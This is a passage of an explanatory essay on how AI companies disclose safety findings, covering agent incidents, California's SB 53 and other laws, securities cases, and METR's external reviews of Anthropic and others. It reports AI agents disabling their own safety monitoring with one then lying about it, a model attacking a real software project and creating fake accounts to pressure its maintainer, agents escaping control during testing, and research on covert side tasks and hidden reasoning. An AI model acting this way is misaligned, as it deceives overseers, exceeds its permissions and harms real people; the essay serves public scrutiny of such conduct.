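In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable".

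How much of that delay was OpenAI's choice depends on when its staff found the breach. If they found it in September while reading old logs, the main failure was in monitoring, but if they had known since June, they kept the owner of a health system uninformed for months. Uncertainty about the cause would be a poor excuse for that, because the owner can start checking its records once it knows that someone got in and roughly when.

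OpenAI has disclosed incidents before it understood their cause. On 20 October, it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

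### Two accounts of a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own accident in July 2026. It had given several models a hacking challenge, and on 28 July it discovered that some agents had targeted real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's first public account, from August, which reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

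Ten runs in 122 is about 8% across all the models. The rate for Mythos 5 alone was probably higher, because the other models carried out only two of the actions.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no resulting harm and stressed that the test conditions were unlike commercial use. It also said it was adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests, which amounts to admitting that its own precautions had been too weak.

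At first, there was a fairly innocent explanation, which was that Claude could have believed its target was simulated. Anthropic had examined four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. In those, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is in a simulation has made a different kind of mistake from one that knows the target is real. Anthropic said that this assessment did not cover the British test and promised to study that test separately.

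In October the institute tested this explanation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked separately whether such an attack would be harmful, the model often answered yes. Confusion about whether the target was real therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, although a model may not treat everything a tester tells it as true.

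Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could come from the models treating the replays as tests rather than from better behaviour.

Anthropic published its own account that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Those conditions matter for estimating the risk from the product customers use. But Anthropic didn't use them to excuse the model, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

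The institute had a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, since it had run the test that went wrong, and Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the test conditions. Each also published something that reflected badly on itself, which makes it easier to trust their shared finding that Mythos 5 behaved seriously badly in a test with few safeguards. This fuller analysis came out about two months after the first announcement, but the August account had already named the model and given the number of runs and actions.

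### When is it right to wait?

A company that waits to comment makes fewer mistakes. The San Francisco fire department spoke early and did not mention the driver who had caused the crash. Publishing technical details too soon can help other attackers, so OpenAI had good reason to tell a software supplier about a flaw before describing it publicly.

A company can have good reasons to withhold an explanation of the cause, or details that could do harm, but these don't justify repeating a statement that staff know to be false. By 6:28 a.m. on 3 October, Cruise employees had a link to a video showing the car moving again. They could have stopped telling reporters that it hadn't moved again, whether or not they knew why it had.

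Cruise's leaders were probably right that a correction would bring more bad headlines. Those headlines came anyway, three days later, and readers learned of the dragging from a politician instead of Cruise. An early correction might not have saved the company's permit, because California's grounds for suspending it included the danger of the car's behaviour as well as Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour.

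A more careful first statement would have made the correction easier. When communications staff wrote that the car had come to a complete stop, their longest video lasted 14 seconds and didn't show what happened after the impact. They could have told reporters, "A Nissan hit the woman first and threw her in front of our car, which also hit her. We are still retrieving the full recording." That statement would still have been true the next morning, and it would have corrected the false news stories just as well.

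## What does the law require companies to say?

Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash to its federal regulator, and its false report led to a criminal case. Its head of communications was probably right that the company had no legal duty to tell reporters anything. Similarly, a few recent laws require AI companies to disclose safety findings, often only to a government office, while older laws against misleading investors and customers apply to whatever the companies choose to say in public.

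### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The flattery that OpenAI's testers partly noticed in GPT-4o would not meet that definition.

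A large developer must publish and follow a framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of these risks, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report.

Legislators chose not to specify how detailed these summaries must be. A company could probably comply while leaving out the margin of error, the number of runs and the version it tested. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the legislators' approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

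SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A true statement can still be misleading. For example, if a company said that the invented agent from earlier "left its log intact in 99.94% of its actions" as proof that it could control dangerous models, the company might break the law even though the figure is correct.

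The ban has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Even if the ban covered the sentence "not yet by a factor of 2", Anthropic could probably defend it under this exception, because its central estimate was just below two.

Legislators added the exception late, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists it among several changes that weakened the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and made companies' assessments of their internally used models confidential. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers.

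Companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's reports. But these rules apparently don't cover a caveat that an editor cut from an earlier draft, so nobody has to mark the cut or keep the draft.

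A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can't request these reports. Starting in 2027, the office will give legislators and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

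SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

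In the cases OpenAI disclosed in October, agents weakened the company's monitoring, and one agent then lied about it. These cases look closer to the fourth category, but OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the cases didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Who can report a misleading statement?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, a company may not stop them from reporting it or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

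A tester who thinks an editor has made a system card materially misleading could therefore tell the attorney general. If the company fired her and she showed in court that her report was one of the reasons, the company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she told a journalist instead.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. This could reduce the kind of structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

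*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Contractors lost their protection entirely, and a communications employee who sees a caveat removed probably isn't covered by the new rules. She could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of SB 53, so contractors lost more than she did.

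Securities law also bars companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements had discouraged such reports. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

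### New York and the dispute over state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. The compromise replaced much of the text but kept several original provisions.

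According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow detailed safety frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents. When Hochul announced the agreement, she said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. She said the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

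New York and California also differ in who can add detail to their disclosure requirements later. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will have broad power to write and enforce rules. The department might specify what disclosures must contain, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves to the companies.

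The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down, and neither seems to have happened to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

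States have meanwhile kept adding rules. Ziosi notes that Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met Trump in late September and endorsed industry self-regulation. The same month, California finished a legislative session that produced two laws on independent AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to write AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

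### What Brussels sees and what the public sees

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's cut-off, poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

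In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it obeys the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules for the most capable models.

| Subject | What the government receives | What the public receives |
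|---|---|---|
| California: a newly released model | The same report as the public, unless it investigates | A summary of the risk assessments and their results |
| California: models used inside the company | A confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Nothing required |
| California: a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No individual reports; officials prepare an anonymized yearly summary |
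| EU code: a new model | A full report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| EU code: a serious incident | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |

The code requires the full report to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The system cards that Reed and colleagues graded had no close equivalent of either. The AI Office should now receive both, but a company may remove them from the public summary to protect commercial secrets or its safeguards.

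On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

That ground covers what a company tells officials, so it wouldn't apply to a softened sentence in a launch post, though general EU consumer law forbids misleading customers. The EU's approach therefore does more to keep findings complete in reports to officials than in public statements. Since the same date, EU whistleblower rules have also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

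### The Google+ memo

US securities law doesn't require companies to tell investors every important fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence isn't fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can be. A company might therefore lawfully withhold a worrying safety test result, but mislead investors if it describes the same danger as something that could happen one day.

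Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced that accusation over the social network Google+. In March 2018, Google's staff found a bug that had let outside apps see some users' private profile data for about three years. Legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning executives that disclosure would probably draw regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, then in the news. Google fixed the bug and didn't tell the public about it.

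In its next two quarterly filings, Alphabet told investors that the risks it had described in its annual report hadn't materially changed. In that report, it had warned that privacy and security problems could harm the business. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the memo in October, and shareholders sued.

A trial judge dismissed the case against Alphabet in 2020, but a federal appeals court revived the main claims the next year. It held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether it had deceived anyone.

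In Google's defence, it had found no evidence that any developer had misused the data, and large companies fix bugs all the time. But it had kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it had little chance of finding misuse from the previous three years.

The appeals court's decision applies in California, where many AI companies are based. In 2024 Facebook asked the Supreme Court to reject similar reasoning in another case, but the justices dismissed the appeal without ruling on it. An AI company takes the same risk as Alphabet if it tells investors that its agents "could" evade monitoring when they already have. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster progress would raise this problem only if the company believed at the time that it had already met the threshold.

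### The SolarWinds security statement

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in an update to the software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

Since 2017, SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing strong password rules and tight limits on who could access sensitive data. The SEC quoted internal assessments and messages in which staff described serious failures in both areas. In a 2018 presentation, Brown warned that the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

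Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024 but let the agency pursue fraud claims over the company's Security Statement. SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers, but investors could read it too. The same reasoning could apply to a system card or a safety page.

The judge dismissed the claims about blog posts and press releases that praised SolarWinds' security, because the praise was too vague for investors to rely on. He also dismissed the claims about the company's first filing on the hack, taking into account that SolarWinds wrote it within days of learning about the hack. That should reassure companies that have to describe an incident before they understand it.

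The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court found that SolarWinds committed fraud, so the 2024 ruling is one trial judge's opinion that the SEC had described a plausible claim.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that rating to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

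OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

The reply may be correct, but it shows a weakness in SB 53. OpenAI wrote the rule, then explained what it meant in the same document that introduced the model. The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require this for a clarification. A company can more easily present a change as a clarification when its framework is imprecise.

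The second complaint is harder to explain as a misreading. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

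OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. That is a fair answer for hacking, where OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess.

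If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and left them out of its system cards, it might have failed to summarize its assessments. If it never assigned them, it might have failed to follow its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the penalty for either is at most $1 million per violation.

### California's lawsuit and other cases

Most of the pressure on OpenAI has come through older laws. In August, several state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have violated consumer protection and other laws. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

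California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Under the unfair competition law, the state generally has to prove that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that anyone intended it to. OpenAI might therefore be liable even if the people who wrote its assurances didn't know what another team had seen.

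Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The counts may use different definitions, and a prosecutor has a reason to prefer the larger one. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Those details would help explain why the counts differ.

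OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. A spokesman pointed to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including the technical and independent reports it had published, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

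Four days before California sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders rather than damages.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, claiming that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also faced claims about two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. It said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police, according to Action News Jax. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users. These are still allegations, and Florida's, like the one against Meta,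 will depend on which internal warnings existed and who received them.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make companies more honest?

Liability gives lawyers a reason to remove false claims before publication. Someone who knows about the Google+ settlement has a strong argument for changing "could happen" to "has happened". Alphabet paid $350 million in that settlement, and the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay even more for misleading consumers. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large AI company could treat as a minor expense, so the older laws probably deter it more.

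Lawyers also have reasons to make a statement vaguer. In the SolarWinds case, the judge's first review let the case proceed over the company's specific claims about passwords, but not over its general praise of its security. A cautious lawyer could conclude that "we take security seriously" is safer than a list of the controls a company uses. SB 53 gives companies a similar reason to be vague, because they must follow whatever they put in their frameworks and can choose how much to promise. Saying nothing is safer still where the law doesn't require a statement, as in most interviews and blog posts.

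A company's candid disclosures can also be used as evidence against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published neither, the state would have had less evidence to cite. Courts could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty, as prosecutors did when they credited Cruise for its internal investigation.

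The effect on internal writing may be worse, because executives also rely on it. The Google+ memo and Brown's presentation became evidence because staff had described problems plainly to colleagues. Security executives warned the court in the SolarWinds case that using such documents against companies would discourage people from discussing weaknesses frankly. Meta's lawyers had already advised researchers to remove passages that investigators could use. If lawyers at an AI company did the same, the chief executive might read a softened finding, believe it, and repeat it to the public.

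Companies can't avoid all liability by keeping internal reports vague. They still have to give regulators the information the law requires, and vague reports make it harder to show that a public statement was reasonable. A written record that staff tested a claim, discussed its limits and kept those limits in the published text would be good evidence of good faith under SB 53.

Caveats can protect a company too. US securities law shields many forecasts if specific warnings accompany them, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering. For the invented agent, a lawyer should prefer "12 of 200 trials of an early version; we have not retested the release version" to "the agent reliably preserves its log", because the first statement, though less flattering, is much harder to attack as misleading.

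## Can outside evaluators publish what they find?

A lawyer may persuade a company to remove a misleading sentence, but readers still have to trust the company's account of what its tests found. An outside evaluator can examine the evidence on readers' behalf, but how much it can publish depends on its agreement with the company. The company controls the evidence and can refuse to share it.

### What the agreement decides

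Suppose an evaluator wants to check the finding that the invented agent deleted its log in 12 of 200 trials. The evaluator needs access to the transcripts and the model, because a summary would only contain the company's own count. It also needs to choose its own questions, because if it may only recount the deletions, it can confirm the 12 but can't ask why nobody tested the release version.

The agreement also settles who controls the evaluator's text. Publication review lets the company read a draft and ask for changes, a right of redaction lets it remove particular facts, and a veto lets it stop publication. Some agreements let the evaluator tell readers that the company removed something. Without that right, the evaluator may have to publish an incomplete argument without telling readers that anything is missing.

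An evaluator that depends on the company's fees, or hopes to be invited back, may tone down its criticism before the company sees the report.

Evaluators can avoid these terms if anyone can download the model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from the nonprofit METR, lists 15 evaluations of particular models that METR has done since 2023. It did 12 in partnership with the developer and three without any company's involvement. Those three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. An evaluator can test the public version of a closed model after release, but needs the company's help to see unreleased versions or internal records.

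### A trial run with Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the draft with and without the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four tests.

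| Test | What METR asked | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small technical details about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research, with every gap marked |
| Justification | Do the public reasons hold up? | Yes; the details could help people misuse models or help competitors |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between Anthropic's interests and openness reasonable? | Yes; publishing the details would have added little or done harm |
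| Materiality | Do the missing details affect METR's own assessment? | Two sets of details did |

The material details Anthropic withheld were an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better methods, and an account of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold them but asked it to summarize what was missing. Anthropic then told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers who relied on METR on this point were ultimately relying on Anthropic.

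The exchange with METR improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed.

One correction concerned the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning look more innocent than it is. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction does not imply that Anthropic had been hiding anything.

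METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's private answers were accurate. It had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the model had never been seen deliberately doing badly on tests. It then sought interviews with employees who hadn't read the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one volunteer, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. That is a small sample, but the method is good because a company would find it hard to coach staff who don't know what it has said.

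Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR had an "informal understanding" that the review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. This arrangement worked in this case, where both sides agreed that the risk was low. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, it might have wanted a firmer agreement.

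### Reviewing the same report twice

The improvement had a drawback for readers, who could see that METR had once counted six significant issues but not what all of them were. METR handled this better the next year, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published both reviews. It recommended the first review because it covered the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's reviews that spring.

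The later review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), applied the same four tests to five redacted passages. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But it also thought that part of one passage could have been published with little downside, and that the label on another, which Anthropic had marked as removed for "public safety", should also have mentioned the company's own security.

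These tests apply only to gaps that the company has marked. Anthropic had also told METR many things privately that it never put in the report, and METR didn't judge whether each one belonged there. At least one of them concerned a published result. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Privately, it told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.

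METR included this caveat in its review. The correction made Opus 4.6 look less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more likely to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed both points.

Private evidence can also lead an evaluator to drop an objection. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. METR noted in the review that private correspondence had resolved the issue, but readers can't judge the explanation themselves.

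### Four companies and a silent exit

METR next tried to reduce the companies' control over its text. Between February and March 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

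METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could leave at any time before approving its disclosures, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. The four companies in the report stayed to the end, but if a fifth had left because it disliked its private report, the public would not know. Readers therefore can't assume the four are representative of the companies that were willing to give METR access.

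METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It says that companies removed some interesting supporting details and that it didn't tell readers about these redactions. METR also said its need for good relations with companies affected its choices. It needed fairly strong reasons to object to a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped a criticism of a company that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings.

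It is good practice to leave out a claim one can't defend, but leaving out comparisons is harder to justify, because a customer or a regulator would reasonably want to know which company had the weakest controls. METR probably couldn't have recruited all four companies if it had promised to rank them. It stood by its conclusions, and few organisations publish such a frank account of their own compromises.

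### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees got company equipment, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to let evaluators see material that the company can't publish and share reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

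Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding evaluators. Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out much earlier in development. Testing only the final version also reveals little about a company's monitoring or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument well.

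| METR's work | What it could see | The company's power over the text | What readers could learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Anthropic pilot | Drafts with and without redactions, written answers, calls with staff | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | METR's opinion of the redactions |
| Spring 2026, reviews on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | General veto | METR's opinion of marked redactions, but not of other omissions |
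| May 2026, four companies | Internal models, raw reasoning, private information | Approval of non-public facts, but not of the report; silent exit | Only removals that METR thought highly relevant |
| 20 October 2026, Anthropic's misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction of any part, neither used | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| 5 November 2026, research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information, but no veto | That redactions existed, and whether findings depended on them |

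The review of 20 October came out after the new arrangement began but was done under older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they had started it before the announcement and expected later work to have different terms.

Accounts of the new redaction right differ slightly. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the November assessment. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but decides what falls into them. METR began its work in August, so older terms may have covered part of it. The two accounts may also describe nearly the same right, because a broad category such as commercial secrets could include most of what a company keeps private.

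The right to mention redactions was valuable because it let METR warn readers at the top of the November assessment that most of its best evidence was missing. Under the May terms, METR could also have noted an important redaction, but only if it judged the redaction relevant enough to mention.

### The committee that asked for the missing pages

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, again saying that the redacted information could help competitors. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

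Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this was no reason to keep them from a committee that could read them in private.

Byrne's distinction seems right but incomplete. If the worry is that rivals will read the evidence, Anthropic has to explain why a committee would be likely to leak it. But every extra copy adds some risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic could let the committee read the evidence under supervision instead of giving it a copy. MPs might not be able to judge the technical argument, but they could see whether the redacted passages look like trade secrets or bad news.

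### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) criticized the arrangement a month before Anthropic announced the details, answering "No" to the question in the paper's title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Disclosure helps readers discount a favourable verdict, but it doesn't show how much to discount it. It is also hard to find people who understand these models well and have no friends at the few companies that build them.

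METR's funding is harder to assess. It takes no payment for this work but does accept free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models), which Gyges points out are worth money. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the tokens from its autumn assessment mostly for data analysis, so they seem more like a resource for the work than a fee. METR could still be reluctant to lose access to them.

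Gyges also traces money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. If the $10 million was part of that, it made up about a seventh. With that much funding, METR depends less on any one grant, but the total doesn't show how many of its other donors also have a stake in AI companies.

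METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Bot Mutiny estimates that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

That is true of a general inspection, but a small team can still test a specific claim. In the 2025 pilot, asking for details was enough to reveal that an answer about training was wrong. But evaluators have to know which question to ask, and a small team is much less likely to find a problem that nobody has mentioned to it.

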